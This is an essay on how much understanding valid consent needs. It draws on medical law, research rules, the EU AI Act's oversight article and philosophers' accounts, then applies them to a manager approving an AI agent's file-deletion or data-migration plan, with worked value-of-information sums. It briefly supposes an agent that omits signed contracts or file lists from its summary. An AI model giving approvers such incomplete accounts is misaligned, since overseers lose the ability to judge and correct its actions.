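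Valid consent can also require much less understanding than it does in medicine. Under the UK Supreme Court's *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* (2026), a person who lacks the capacity to choose where to live may still validly consent to confinement in a care home. They need only enough awareness of their living arrangements to know and communicate whether they are happy with them. *The Attorney General for Northern Ireland's Reference (Deprivation of Liberty)* (Kelly, Butler-Cole and Ruck Keene, 2026) notes that this is a lower test than capacity. The ruling is about the right to liberty, so it does not lower the standard for surgery.

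### Key information in research

US research regulations come closer to requiring that people receive the gist. Since January 2019, the Common Rule, which governs most federally funded research on people, has required consent to begin with "a concise and focused presentation of the key information" most likely to help someone understand why they might or might not want to take part. The consent form as a whole must also do more than "merely provide lists of isolated facts".

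When the government published the revised rule in 2017, it suggested five topics that would usually belong at the start:

- that this is research and taking part is voluntary
- its purpose, length and procedures
- the foreseeable risks
- the expected benefits
- the alternatives

This resembles MacDonald's list for R, although the government wrote its list for disclosure and MacDonald wrote his to test capacity. The government's list does not specifically mention random assignment, which participants understood worst in the studies Tam and colleagues pooled. A researcher who followed the five headings mechanically could therefore leave out something participants particularly needed to hear.

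The Common Rule's key-information requirement also governs only what researchers present, so a researcher can comply with a clear opening page that a participant skims. The small trial in which parents of newborns received a one-page cover sheet gives little reason to expect that a summary alone will solve this problem. The EU's Clinical Trials Regulation goes further by requiring someone to verify during an interview that the participant has understood the information. But it sets no pass mark, so the interviewer has to judge how much understanding is enough.

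The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has separate consent regulations for trials of drugs and medical devices, including privately funded trials. In 2022 it proposed adding the key-information requirement to these regulations. In March 2024 the FDA and the office that oversees the Common Rule published draft guidance on how to select and present key information. Even final FDA guidance is only a recommendation, so a sponsor can use another approach that meets the regulations.

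### What people overseeing AI must be able to understand

The EU's AI Act contains a requirement about understanding, but it applies to people who oversee AI systems rather than to everyone who approves an AI agent's plan. Article 14 covers *high-risk* systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants. Companies must supply these systems in such a way that the people overseeing them are enabled, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

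- "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it

Amendments have postponed the start of these obligations from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, including recruitment. For AI in products that EU safety laws already cover, such as toys, the start date has moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

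Most of this is compatible with the gist standard. A recruiter could understand that a screening system tends to undervalue career breaks, and that a low score does not prove an applicant unsuitable, without knowing how the system calculated the score. But a recruiter who has to detect anomalies also needs access to the details. If the system rejects every applicant from one university, a recruiter who sees only the summary "ranked the candidates by suitability" will not notice the problem.

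Article 14 also differs from informed consent because it is mainly about understanding the system. A recruiter might know the system's general weaknesses and still approve a particular shortlist without noticing whom it left out. Article 14 requires that overseers be "enabled" to understand the system, but a company can give them the means to do so without ensuring that they use them. Article 14 probably wouldn't help the manager with the shared drive, because an agent that tidies up old files is unlikely to count as high-risk, even if the files include contracts that the firm must keep.

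For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, the Act also requires at least two competent people to verify an identification separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some uses in policing and border control. The overseers therefore have to check the particular match, as well as know how the system works and where it tends to fail.

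## Philosophical arguments about what must be understood

A surgeon can win in court and still have wronged the patient. In ethics, consent is *valid* if it waives a person's right, making permissible an act that would otherwise wrong them. Philosophers disagree about how much a person must understand to give valid consent, and some think a person can give it without knowing of any risks.

### The standard view

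According to what Millum and Bromwich call the *standard view*, people must understand everything that a doctor or researcher has to disclose to them. They find this view in the main codes of research ethics, starting with the Nuremberg Code of 1947. The reasoning is that information helps people decide only if they understand it. Alexander Capron, a scholar of health law, wrote that disclosure without comprehension would be "pointless".

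The standard view has two main versions. David Wendler and Christine Grady hold that people must understand the facts that are relevant to their interests. Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp hold that they must understand the facts that they themselves would consider relevant to the decision. Both versions usually require people to understand a serious side effect. They may differ over a fact such as a drug's capsule being made from pork gelatin, which doesn't affect anyone's health but could lead a patient whose religion forbids pork to refuse the drug.

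Faden and Beauchamp base their version on autonomy, or self-rule. Taylor (2024), in *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance*, quotes their claim that someone who acts on relevant false beliefs is "less than fully autonomous". But Faden and Beauchamp require consent to be only substantially autonomous, which takes *substantial understanding*, a grasp of the important facts but not of everything that bears on the decision. Taylor rejects the link to autonomy, arguing that ignorance can undermine a person's consent without making the decision less autonomous.

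Neither version requires people to memorize figures. Millum and Bromwich think a fair reading of the research codes would require people to understand the approximate size and likelihood of the most common and most serious harms. A patient who remembers the 2% stroke risk as 5% would probably pass, while one who remembers no risk would fail. The standard view mainly concerns which facts a person must understand, and the gist standard concerns how precisely they must understand them, so someone could hold both. They conflict when a patient would accept a 1% risk but refuse a 4% one. Faden and Beauchamp would have to say that this patient needs to know something close to the actual figure, because the difference is relevant to the decision.

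### Unknown and withheld risks

Millum and Bromwich use two imaginary drug trials to argue against the standard view. In both, the drug has risks A, B, C and D.

- **Unknown risk:** The researcher knows only about A and B, and she has not been careless. She discloses both and adds that there may be unknown risks. The participant understands and agrees.
- **Withheld risk:** The researcher also knows about C, but she says exactly the same things. The participant understands and agrees.

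Their argument then runs as follows:

1. The participant's consent is valid when nobody knows about C. Otherwise hardly anyone could validly join a drug trial.
2. His consent is invalid when the researcher hides C.
3. He understands the same facts in both trials.
4. His understanding therefore cannot explain why only one consent is valid. The explanation must lie in what the researcher did.

They explain that by hiding C, the researcher controlled a decision that belonged to the participant. The main purpose of disclosure is to prevent such control. She must therefore tell him anything she knows that she has reason to think relevant to his decision and judges he would reasonably expect to hear. Wanting to spare him worry doesn't excuse her silence. Silence can also mislead. Up to a third of people who have a lumbar puncture get a headache from it, so a doctor who doesn't mention headaches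 implies that they are not a common risk.

A defender of the standard view could require the participant to understand only the relevant facts that the researcher knows. This gives the right result in both trials, but Millum and Bromwich ask what would justify it. If understanding is meant to let people protect their interests, the researcher's ignorance does not make the participant any safer. Requiring him to understand everything he could have found out is no better, because his consent would then be invalid if an acquaintance had read about C in an unpublished study that the researcher had no access to.

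The third step of the argument is weaker than it looks. In both trials, the participant presumably believes that the researcher has told him about every serious risk she knows. This belief is true when C is unknown but false when she hides it, so in the second trial he is mistaken about how far he can rely on her. Millum and Bromwich could answer that his mistake matters only because she caused it. They give a similar answer about a participant who has already heard about C from someone else. His consent seems valid despite the researcher's silence, which might suggest that valid consent depends on understanding. They argue instead that she tried to control his decision and failed, so she disrespected him without invalidating his consent.

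The first step can also be disputed. Taylor recounts an example from the philosopher Tom Dougherty in which Candace asks Courtney to store some antique skis that once belonged to Stalin. Courtney, who would refuse to store a dictator's property, agrees because she doesn't know whose they were. In one version Candace knows and hides it, and in the other she doesn't know either. Candace is blameless in the second version, but in both Courtney has the same state of mind and agrees to something she would have refused had she known. Perhaps, then, the consent in the unknown-risk trial only seems valid because the researcher did nothing wrong.

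The best reply is that the participant accepted unknown risks after the researcher warned him about them, whereas nobody warned Courtney that the skis might have an unwelcome history. But if this is why his consent is valid, then its validity depends on his understanding the gist that the drug could harm him in ways nobody can yet predict.

### The minimal view

Millum and Bromwich conclude that a person has to understand only three things to give valid consent:

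- that someone is asking for their consent
- how to give or refuse it
- what they are being asked to permit

A person who does not understand what act is being proposed is not consenting to it. If a doctor asks to draw blood and the patient thinks she is asking about the traffic, his "yes" does not permit her to draw his blood. But he can know what a blood draw is without knowing its risks, just as someone can lend a friend a car without knowing what the friend wants it for.

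This minimum differs from even the crudest gist in fuzzy-trace theory, which for the neck operation includes the possibility of a stroke. The minimal view requires the patient to understand only which rights she is giving up, so a patient who knows that the surgeon will open her neck and clear an artery meets it even if she thinks nothing can go wrong. The minimal view is therefore closer to the "broad terms" of English battery law than to the gist standard.

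Millum and Bromwich (2018), in *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, describe a patient who fails the gist standard badly. Miguel has advanced lung cancer and joins an early trial of a vaccine that is very unlikely to help him. His doctor explains the risks and gives him time to ask questions. A week later she asks whether the risks worry him, and he replies, "I'm sure this is safe—you're a doctor, after all!" If Miguel knows what injection he is permitting, he meets their three conditions.

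Miguel believes there are no risks, which is a much larger mistake than not knowing about risk C. The participant in the paired trials knew about A and B and knew there might be others. The two trials therefore show at most that a person can validly consent without knowing about a particular risk, not that someone with Miguel's belief can validly consent.

The minimal view is less permissive in practice than it sounds, because Millum and Bromwich don't think researchers may enroll everyone who gives valid consent. They imagine Billy, who has epilepsy and is considering a trial of a brain implant. He stares out of the window while the doctor explains the trial, and barely skims the form. He realizes that surgeons will open his skull and put something in his brain, so his consent may be valid, but Millum and Bromwich agree that it would be wrong to enroll him. If the doctor talked in jargon,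 she failed to disclose the risks properly. Even if she explained them well, she has a separate professional duty to help him decide well, and this duty grows with what he has at stake. They therefore think researchers should sometimes test whether participants understand the risks.

This would also explain why the biobank experts were reluctant to exclude people who had failed items on the experts' own list. Those people understood enough to give permission, and low-risk research was unlikely to lead them into a terrible decision.

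### When someone else has checked the risks

Gopal Sreenivasan had earlier criticized the standard view on different grounds. In *Does Informed Consent to Research Require Comprehension?* (2007), he argues that it confuses an ethical aspiration with a minimum standard, makes researchers solely responsible for whether participants understand, and would require them to stop many perfectly ethical studies.

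Bromwich (2014) reconstructs Sreenivasan's argument in *Understanding, interests and informed consent*. Suppose people need to understand a trial's risks so that they can protect their own interests. In some trials, an independent committee has confirmed that the expected benefits to participants outweigh the risks. Those participants' medical interests are already safe, so Sreenivasan thinks their consent is valid even if they misjudge the risks and benefits.

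Bromwich replies that hardly any trials fit this description. Researchers need data, so they add blood tests, scans and biopsies that carry some risk and don't benefit the patient. Even a trial comparing two accepted treatments is therefore usually riskier than ordinary care. The exceptions are studies that add no procedures and only record patients' outcomes. But participants in those studies who think their care is designed for their own benefit are correct, so there is no misconception to excuse. Sreenivasan can't extend the argument to all low-risk trials either, because it works only if the participants' interests are fully protected.

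This is convincing for patients who could get equally good care outside the trial. It is less convincing for someone who has no other access to treatment and might gain a great deal from a trial while still misunderstanding it. Sreenivasan's argument may therefore apply to a few people, but it is far too narrow to justify most of the consent that surveys have found inadequate.

Sreenivasan also suggested that if the risks are favorable, researchers should treat ignorant consent like ignorant refusal. Everyone accepts that people may refuse a trial without understanding it. Bromwich answers that someone who refuses in ignorance may miss a benefit, but someone who agrees in ignorance lets others intrude on their body. The same asymmetry applies to the manager with the shared drive. Rejecting the agent's plan unread leaves the drive cluttered, while approving it unread can destroy the firm's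 contracts.

### The refugee and the medic

Dougherty, in *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding*, offers what is probably the strongest counterexample to the minimal view. Mortar fire has trapped a refugee in a damaged shelter, and a medic has three options:

- Pull the refugee out now, with a 50% risk of paralysis.
- Wait for engineers who could do it safely, with a 10% chance that the shelter collapses first and kills the refugee.
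- Prop up the shelter with a beam, which would crush the refugee's foot.

The two share no language. The medic manages to convey the first option through gestures, and the refugee gives a thumbs-up.

The refugee knows what the medic is asking to do and how to refuse. The medic has hidden nothing and has explained as much as possible, so the consent looks valid on the minimal view. Dougherty says it is invalid because the refugee doesn't know about the risk of paralysis or the other options. The medic must do what is best for the refugee, as if the refugee were unconscious, and can't use the thumbs-up to justify the rescue.

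Millum and Bromwich could treat the refugee's case as they treat Billy's and say that the consent is valid but the medic has a duty of care not to rely on it. Dougherty points out, however, that other defects invalidate consent even when the person asking can do nothing about them. For example, a patient with a severe cognitive disability may be unable to consent no matter how well the doctor behaves. Since Millum and Bromwich accept that consent requires capacity, they need a reason to treat drastic ignorance differently.

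Dougherty can also accept that consent is valid when nobody knows about a risk. The principle behind the refugee case applies when the person relying on the consent *knows* that the other is too badly placed to choose. The medic knows this, but a researcher who gave a patient a radium enema in 1900 did not, because nobody had yet discovered the danger.

On Dougherty's account, a person must understand the major risks and benefits and the alternatives. They do not have to understand minor side effects or, perhaps, the purpose of a study, even if the researcher has to disclose them. This is close to the gist standard, but it requires more than the crudest level of gist. The refugee would have to know that the risk of paralysis from the rescue was very large, not just that paralysis was possible, but would not have to know that the risk was exactly 50%.

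The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on informed consent raises another difficulty. If disclosure serves only to prevent abuses such as deceit, it is hard to explain why a doctor who discovers that a patient has misunderstood a crucial risk should try to explain it again, even if the first explanation was excellent. Millum and Bromwich can appeal to the doctor's duty to help patients decide well. They also say that researchers risk exercising illegitimate control if they keep using explanations that they know people don't understand when better ones are available. This concedes a good deal to their critics, because it implies that a surgeon who knew that most patients left the consultation expecting no risk of stroke could not keep giving the same talk if a better one were available.

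The table applies the accounts to two patients who have agreed to the neck operation. Both heard a clear explanation and know what the surgeon will do and what the alternatives are.

| Account | Patient who believes there is no risk of stroke | Patient who thinks the risk is 5% instead of 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Wendler and Grady | Invalid | Probably valid |
| Faden and Beauchamp | Invalid, if the risk would matter to the patient | Valid, unless the difference would matter to the patient |
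| Millum and Bromwich | Valid, but the surgeon may have a duty to correct the mistake | Valid |
| Dougherty | Invalid, at least if the surgeon knows about the mistake | Probably valid |
| Gist standard | Not adequately informed | Adequately informed |

### Consent under a description

The philosopher Onora O'Neill has pointed out a problem for all these accounts. People consent to an act under a particular description, but any act has many true descriptions, and someone who agrees to it under one may not have agreed to it under another. The teacher in Schwartz's example agreed to have part of her thyroid removed but not to put her voice at risk, although the same operation did both.

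A gist is one description of an act, so a person who approves the act under a correct gist has not necessarily approved everything else that is true of it. But nobody could consent if they had to know every true description. Millum and Bromwich point out that a blood draw is "doing something to someone's body" and also a steel cylinder moving in a certain direction at a certain speed. They choose the description that captures which rights both sides understand the person to be waiving. A patient who lets a nurse "draw blood" permits a thin needle in the arm and a small sample, but not the removal of two pints.

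They test this on Vincent, who agrees to let his doctor insert a needle into his arm for a muscle biopsy. He imagines the kind used for blood tests, but the biopsy needle is much larger, and he would have refused if he had known. The scope of his permission depends on what he and his doctor each took "needle" to include.

| What the doctor meant | What Vincent took her to mean | What he permitted |
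|---|---|---|
| The large biopsy needle | Any medical needle | The biopsy needle |
| Any medical needle | A blood-test needle | Only a blood-test needle |
| The large biopsy needle | A blood-test needle | Nothing |

Vincent doesn't have to picture the right needle to understand what he is agreeing to. If a friend texts that she is waiting outside in her car, the recipient can imagine a red Corvette, find a white Mini and still have understood the message. But it is hard to tell a wrong mental picture from a misunderstanding, because Vincent himself may not know whether he merely pictured a small needle or thought he was agreeing only to a small one.

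### Approving a summary

Suppose the agent summarizes its plan for the shared drive as "Clear out old files to free up space", and the manager approves. On Millum and Bromwich's account, the approval covers the contracts if the manager took "old files" to mean any file that nobody had opened for two years, but only the drafts if the manager took it to mean abandoned drafts. It may be unclear whether an agent means anything by its words, but the manager's understanding can still be compared with the steps the agent will carry out.

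A broad approval also has limits. In Dougherty's example, Taylor asks to surprise Cameron, and Cameron agrees. If the surprise is a punch, Cameron could fairly object that this was not what they had in mind. Likewise, a manager who tells an agent to do "whatever it takes" to free up space has permitted a range of actions, but probably not deleting the payroll records.

Whether the agent has already looked at the files also matters. If it has listed them and leaves the contracts out of its summary, it is like the researcher who hid risk C. If it asks for approval before looking, neither side knows that the plan affects any contracts, as in the unknown-risk trial. Treating these cases differently would reward a developer for building an agent that asks for approval before it looks at the files.

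Millum and Bromwich face this problem in the case of a careless researcher who hasn't read about a well-known risk. They think she breaches a professional duty, but that the participant's consent is still valid because she can't control his decision with information she doesn't have. Dougherty thinks her duty to disclose covers what she could reasonably be expected to know, so her carelessness can invalidate his consent. Dougherty's answer seems better for an agent that could check the folder in seconds. Dougherty also criticizes a researcher who hands out no information sheets because nobody reads them. She isn't trying to control anyone, but she has still failed the participants. An agent that leaves out the file list because users always click "approve" has failed its users in the same way.

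The person asking for approval doesn't have to anticipate everything that might matter to the approver. In another version of Miguel's story, he is terrified of beards and would have refused to join the trial if he had known that the lead researcher had one. His doctor had no reason to mention it, and Millum and Bromwich think his consent is clearly valid. An approval can therefore be valid even if the approver never learned a decisive detail. An agent can't be expected to know that the manager treasures a ten-year-old party invitation, but it can be expected to know that a folder called "Signed contracts" might be important.

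One remedy is to let the approver ask for more information. Testing Treatments' *Information and consent* says patients should have as much information as they want, when they want it. Millum and Bromwich similarly advise researchers to start with what most people would find relevant, then ask whether the person wants to know more. Dougherty adds that people who choose not to read a clear disclosure are responsible for much of what they miss, just as they are when they skip terms and conditions of a reasonable length.

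But offering an approver more detail doesn't determine what they have permitted. Vincent's doctor had invited him to look at the equipment, and the consent form described the needle accurately. Millum and Bromwich think the doctor plausibly did nothing wrong by going ahead, yet Vincent's consent may still have been invalid. Dougherty allows people to accept a risk without understanding its nature, provided they know roughly how likely and how bad it is. But they can't take responsibility in this way for not knowing that a major risk or an alternative exists.

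A "See details" link below "Clear out old files" would therefore do little to help the manager, who has no reason to suspect that the details matter. "Permanently delete 3,400 files, including signed contracts" would give them a reason to open the list. A manager who approved that request without opening the list could still complain that the agent had chosen files badly, but not that it had deleted contracts without permission.

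## How much detail the stakes justify: a worked calculation

The gist may be enough for small decisions while grave ones require the approver to understand the details, or higher stakes may only require someone to check the approver's understanding more carefully. Bioethicists have argued since the 1980s over a similar question about capacity, whether a patient needs more of it when the decision is riskier. Their dispute helps to show which of the two should change as the stakes rise.

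### Stricter standards for riskier choices

James Drane proposed a sliding scale with three levels, which Culver and Gert (1990), in *The Inadequacy of Incompetence*, set out and criticize.

| Situation | What the patient must show |
|---|---|
| Safe, very beneficial treatment with few alternatives | Awareness of the situation, and a yes |
| Doubtful diagnosis, somewhat dangerous or unreliable treatment, or real alternatives | Understanding of the risks and outcomes of each option, and a decision based on it |
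| A choice that looks irrational and threatens the patient's life | Reasons that connect the medical issues to the patient's own values |

The second level is close to the gist standard, and the third adds an explanation of why the choice suits the patient. No level requires the patient to know more figures than the one before.

Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock defended a similar view in *Deciding for Others* (1989). They would require minimal competence to accept a safe, life-saving procedure and the highest level to refuse it. English judges have said much the same. Berens and Kim (2022), in *Should Assessments of Decision-Making Capacity Be Risk-Sensitive?*, quote a ruling on refusing treatment: "The more serious the decision, the greater the capacity required."

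On this view, a patient can be competent to accept a treatment but not to refuse it. Mark Wicclair objected to this asymmetry, as did Culver and Gert. The asymmetry is especially odd as a rule about how much detail a patient needs, because accepting and refusing depend on the same information. To make either choice about the neck operation sensibly, a patient has to compare the risk of a stroke if they have surgery with the risk if they don't.

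Culver and Gert also imagine two doctors who agree fully on what a patient understands but disagree about how dangerous the illness is. On Drane's scale, one could find the patient competent to refuse further tests and the other could find the patient incompetent. *Difficult Capacity Cases*, an interview study, describes a similar case from practice. One assessor found a woman with anorexia and trouble swallowing unable to decide what to eat. After a therapist clarified that certain foods were less likely to choke her than people had thought, a psychiatrist found that she had capacity.

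### What should rise with the stakes

Buchanan and Brock accept the asymmetry as a consequence of balancing patients' freedom against their welfare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the reasoning with a cooking student who makes a perfect omelet nine times out of ten. Her skill is the same whether a failure spoils breakfast or loses her a place at chef school, but a one-in-ten chance of failure may be acceptable only when breakfast is all that's at stake.

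Wilks (1997), in *The Debate over Risk‐related Standards of Competence*, denies that the asymmetry is a real problem. He later compared the patient to a moderately skilled acrobat, who is competent to walk a tightrope with a net but not without one. Pugh (2024), in *Capacity, Autonomy, and Risk*, replies that walking a tightrope competently includes avoiding serious injury, whereas people can make a decision that is fully their own and still be harmed by it.

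A better reply starts from an example in Lawlor (2016), *Cake or Death?*, borrowed from an Eddie Izzard comedy routine. Someone offers a stranger a choice between cake and death. The stranger picks death because he doesn't know the English word and hopes that death is less fattening. He lacks the gist of the choice, so he isn't competent to make it either way. But if he had picked cake, nobody would have needed to find this out, because giving cake to someone who misunderstood does little harm. He needed the same understanding to choose either option, but only choosing death made it necessary to check whether he had it.

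In *A Pragmatic Argument for an Acceptance-Refusal Asymmetry in Competence Requirements*, Douglas (2022) similarly separates the competence a person needs from the test used to detect it. Doctors mostly offer treatments that are good for the patient, so wrongly accepting a refusal usually does more harm than wrongly accepting consent. Douglas therefore suggests a harder test for refusals. Pugh objects that this overlooks the wrong done to competent patients who fail the harder test and are treated against their will. A harder test reduces the number of refusals wrongly accepted only by increasing the number wrongly overridden.

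Pugh would keep the pass mark fixed and gather better evidence when more is at stake, for example by asking for a specialist's opinion or talking to the patient's family. That should reduce both kinds of error. But thorough assessments take up staff time and can distress patients or make them doubt themselves, so they are worth doing only when a mistake would be serious enough. Berens and Kim reviewed 41 publications. The standard of capacity itself rose with the risk in 22 of them, only the amount of evidence required rose in 12, and neither rose in 7. None of the critics objected to requiring better evidence.

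This also seems the right approach to detail. The manager with the shared drive needs to know whether the plan will destroy anything important, however much the files are worth, but how carefully anyone checks should depend on their value.

However, high stakes alone don't make more detail useful. Culver and Gert describe a severely depressed man who is terrified of electroconvulsive therapy. He knows that it would probably cure him and that he has a 20–30% chance of dying without it. He wants to live, but he can't bring himself to sign the form. He already knows the figures, so giving him more detail wouldn't help.

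### When a summary is enough

Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, can help work out how much checking is worthwhile. A summary such as "Move the customer database to the new server" fits many detailed plans, which may differ in the order they copy the records, when they run, and what they do with the old database. Someone who reads only the summary is approving or rejecting all of these plans together.

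The summary is sufficient if either of these conditions holds:

- The approver would give the same answer to every plan that fits the summary.
- The approver would answer some of them differently, but the expected loss from not telling them apart is smaller than the cost of checking.

A patient who would accept the neck operation at any stroke risk below 10% meets the first condition if the summary is "a small risk of stroke, well under 10%", because the exact figure can't change their answer. If a patient would accept a 1% risk but refuse 4%, the same summary covers both risks, so the exact figure could be a decisive detail.

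The expected loss in the second condition is the *value of information*. In words, it is the average result of learning the details before choosing, minus the average result of choosing now. For a plan that the approver can accept or reject, the formula is:

Value of information = Σ pᵢ × max(vᵢ, 0) − max(Σ pᵢ × vᵢ, 0)

Here pᵢ is the probability that the summary stands for plan *i*, and vᵢ is how much better or worse carrying out that plan would be than rejecting it. Σ sums over all the plans, and "max" takes the larger of two numbers. In the first half of the formula, the approver sees each plan and rejects the bad ones, which then count as 0. In the second half, the approver has to accept or reject the whole group.

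The result is never negative, because an ideal approver can ignore useless information. Real people sometimes fail to ignore it, and Reyna found that extra numbers led people to worse answers.

### The data migration

The figures in this example are invented. An AI agent proposes to move a firm's customer records to a new server and shut down the old one, which would gain the firm $10,000. In 1% of the plans that fit this summary, a step permanently deletes records the agent hasn't copied, costing the firm a total of $500,000.

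| What the manager does | Harmless plan (99%) | Plan with a hidden deletion (1%) | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects the plan unread | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Approves on the summary | $10,000 | −$500,000 | $4,900 |
| Checks perfectly, then decides | $10,000 | $0 | $9,900 |

Approving the plan on the summary alone yields an average of 0.99 × $10,000 − 0.01 × $500,000 = $4,900. This is better than rejecting the plan, so a manager who could not check it should approve it. But perfect checking would add $5,000, which is more than the plan is worth without checking.

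No real review is perfect. Suppose an engineer charges $400 to read the steps, catches a share *d* of the hidden deletions, and never stops a harmless plan. The review then adds $5,000 × *d* − $400, so it pays if *d* is more than 8%. An engineer who catches half of the deletions adds $2,100, while one who catches 5% loses the firm $150. Someone who skims 200 steps might catch nothing, so the firm can only know whether a review beats 8% by measuring detection rates.

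False alarms also cost money. If the engineer catches half of the deletions but also rejects a quarter of the harmless plans, the firm gains $2,500 from the deletions it avoids and loses $2,475 from the good plans it turns down. After paying the $400 fee, it would have done better to approve on the summary.

Now suppose the firm has a backup, so a deletion costs only $20,000. Approving on the summary is then worth 0.99 × $10,000 − 0.01 × $20,000 = $9,700, and perfect checking adds $200. The $400 review would lose money even if the engineer caught every deletion. A quick look that costs $5 and catches a tenth of the deletions would still be worthwhile, since it saves $20 on average.

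The manager has the same gist in both versions and the same 1% chance of being wrong about the plan. Whether that gist is enough depends on how much damage the mistake would do and how much work it would take to find it. *Paediatric Preference Prediction*, an article on decisions for children, distinguishes how complex a choice is from how serious it is and whether it can be reversed. The backup makes the deletion reversible, which removes the need for the review even though the plan is just as complex.

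After something goes wrong, people can claim that any overlooked detail was part of the gist. The calculation also helps with this problem, because the manager can do it before approving, using only the information available then. If the firm has a backup and the manager skips the $400 review, a deletion would be bad luck and not evidence of a careless approval. Without a backup, skipping a review that would probably have caught the deletion is a mistake even if the migration goes well.

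### One verified statement

The manager doesn't need to know most of what the engineer reads. In this example, the manager would reject the plan only if it permanently deletes something. Suppose a separate program can reliably check for this for $20 and add the line "Nothing is permanently deleted" to the summary. Every plan that fits the longer summary is then harmless. The manager would approve all of them, so reading the steps has no further value.

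If the program can't confirm the statement, the manager rejects the plan. The average result is $9,900 − $20 = $9,880, compared with $9,500 for a perfect $400 review, so the manager does better despite knowing far fewer of the steps.

The statement "Nothing is permanently deleted" has to come from a check that would fail if the plan contained a deletion. If the agent overlooked a deletion when it wrote the summary, it might also add the statement without realizing it was false, and the chance of a hidden deletion would still be about 1%. A program that misses one deletion in ten reduces that chance to about 0.1% among the plans it passes. The expected loss is then about $505, so a careful engineer's review would still be worth $400. Once the program catches more than about 92% of deletions, even a perfect review is no longer worth that much. The firm could also run the agent from an account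 that cannot delete anything, which would make the statement true whatever the plan contains.

A verified statement covers only what it mentions. A migration that deletes nothing could still put the customer records on a public website, so the firm has to work out which facts would change the manager's answer and verify each one. A statement can also be too broad. If the plan deletes temporary files, "Nothing is permanently deleted" is false, and the manager would reject a harmless plan or pay to have it read. "No customer record is permanently deleted" would be better.

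### Where the calculation stops working

The 1% probability is the least reliable number in the example, because a real manager would rarely know it. The table changes only this probability and keeps the $500,000 loss, the $400 review and the assumption of no false alarms.

| Chance of a hidden deletion | Best answer on the summary alone | Value of perfect checking | Share of deletions the review must catch to pay |
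|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | Approve | $50 | It can't pay |
| 0.1% | Approve | $500 | More than 80% |
| 1% | Approve | $5,000 | More than 8% |
| 5% | Reject | $9,500 | More than about 64% |

At 5%, the manager should reject the unread plan, and a review is worth doing only if it is good enough to make approval safe. A weak review is therefore useful at 1% but not at 5%.

A good record still leaves the probability of a deletion uncertain. If the true rate were 1%, a firm would have about a 5% chance of completing 300 migrations in a row without a deletion. To rule out, with similar confidence, a rate high enough to justify a perfect $400 review, it would need about 3,700 clean migrations. When the probability is this uncertain and the possible loss is this large, a backup or an account without deletion rights is a safer choice than relying on an estimate.

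Averages can also mislead a firm that couldn't survive the loss. If losing $500,000 would bankrupt it, the manager might reasonably count that as a $1 million loss. Approving on the summary is then worth −$100, so the manager should reject the plan unless someone checks it.

The manager's figures may also leave out harm to other people. Suppose that a deletion costs the firm $20,000 but costs its customers another $480,000. The firm saves money by skipping the review, even though the total loss is the same $500,000 that made the review worthwhile. Medicine also makes exceptions for third parties, and Culver and Gert note that courts have occasionally overridden a competent patient's refusal of treatment in order to protect others, such as dependent children.

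Expected cost also can't settle what people have a right to decide. If a surgeon is certain that a patient would agree to the neck operation whatever the details, the value of information is zero, so by the formula there is no point in explaining anything. But operating without asking would still wrong the patient. Pugh borrows the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's example of a smoker who knows that smoking is bad for them. People who think the smoker's choice deserves respect must have some reason other than that the smoker is the best judge of their own good.

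The same applies to refusals. In the migration example, perfect checking is worth $9,900 to a manager who would otherwise reject the plan, almost twice as much as to one who would otherwise approve it. That is a good reason to offer the manager a closer look, but it doesn't entitle the agent to go ahead if the manager refuses. If the old server also holds a colleague's private photographs, the agent needs that colleague's permission to delete them, even if they have no market value and the colleague would probably agree.

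## Experiments with people reviewing AI agents' plans and actions

In the migration example, a $400 review paid for itself only if the engineer caught more than 8% of the hidden deletions. Researchers have begun to show people an AI agent's plan, next action or finished work, with faults in some cases, and count how many faults they miss. Some also vary what the reviewer sees, which can help show whether people judge best from the details, from a statement of their overall meaning, or from both.

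David Broniatowski had already applied fuzzy-trace theory to automated systems. In *Impact of gist intervention on automated system interpretability and user decision making*, Lydia Gleaves and Broniatowski asked 205 online workers to use a tool that detects web links belonging to coordinated misinformation campaigns. People who found the tool easy to interpret did better at the task. They also tended to be better at mathematics and more confident in their mathematical ability, so it isn't clear how much of their success came from understanding the tool.

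### Gist and verbatim summaries

In *Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty*, Quan and Chin (2026) had an AI assistant supply the gist. Participants chose between two options, such as two apartments or two medications, and clicked to uncover one piece of information at a time. Two groups could type notes into a chatbot called SERA and ask it for a summary, while a third group had no assistant. SERA gave one group the essential meaning of their notes and how the options compared, and gave the other a summary that kept the specific details.

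Quan and Chin ran the experiment twice, with 54 people each time. The second time, they invented the scenarios so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. In that run, participants started each scenario with 120 points, lost 3 for each piece of information they looked up and won 50 for choosing the better option. The most important information came first in one scenario and fairly late in another, and the order was random in a third.

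In both experiments, people with SERA chose the better option more often than people without it, especially when the order was random. Whether the summary was gist or verbatim mattered less. In the first experiment, the gist and verbatim groups did not differ significantly in accuracy. In the second, they were about equally accurate overall, but the gist group did better when the order was random. That difference was barely statistically significant, with 18 people in each group, so it needs replicating.

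The gist group in the second experiment also felt more confident than the verbatim group, by about 0.7 points on a seven-point scale. However, more confident participants tended to earn fewer points (a correlation of −0.42).

People who received the gist were not significantly more likely to stop searching at the right time than people who received the verbatim information. Quan and Chin calculated how much information it made sense to collect before stopping, and in the second experiment 44% of the gist group and 42% of the verbatim group stopped within that range. The gist group's advantage appeared larger in the first experiment, but it was not significant there either. People who had SERA uncovered about nine more pieces of information than people who did not.

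Every piece of information the gist group had uncovered stayed on the screen, so they weren't relying on gist alone. The task also suited gist unusually well, because the better option was better overall and no single fact could make it disastrous. In an agent's plan, by contrast, one step can destroy a customer database.

### Plans that look right

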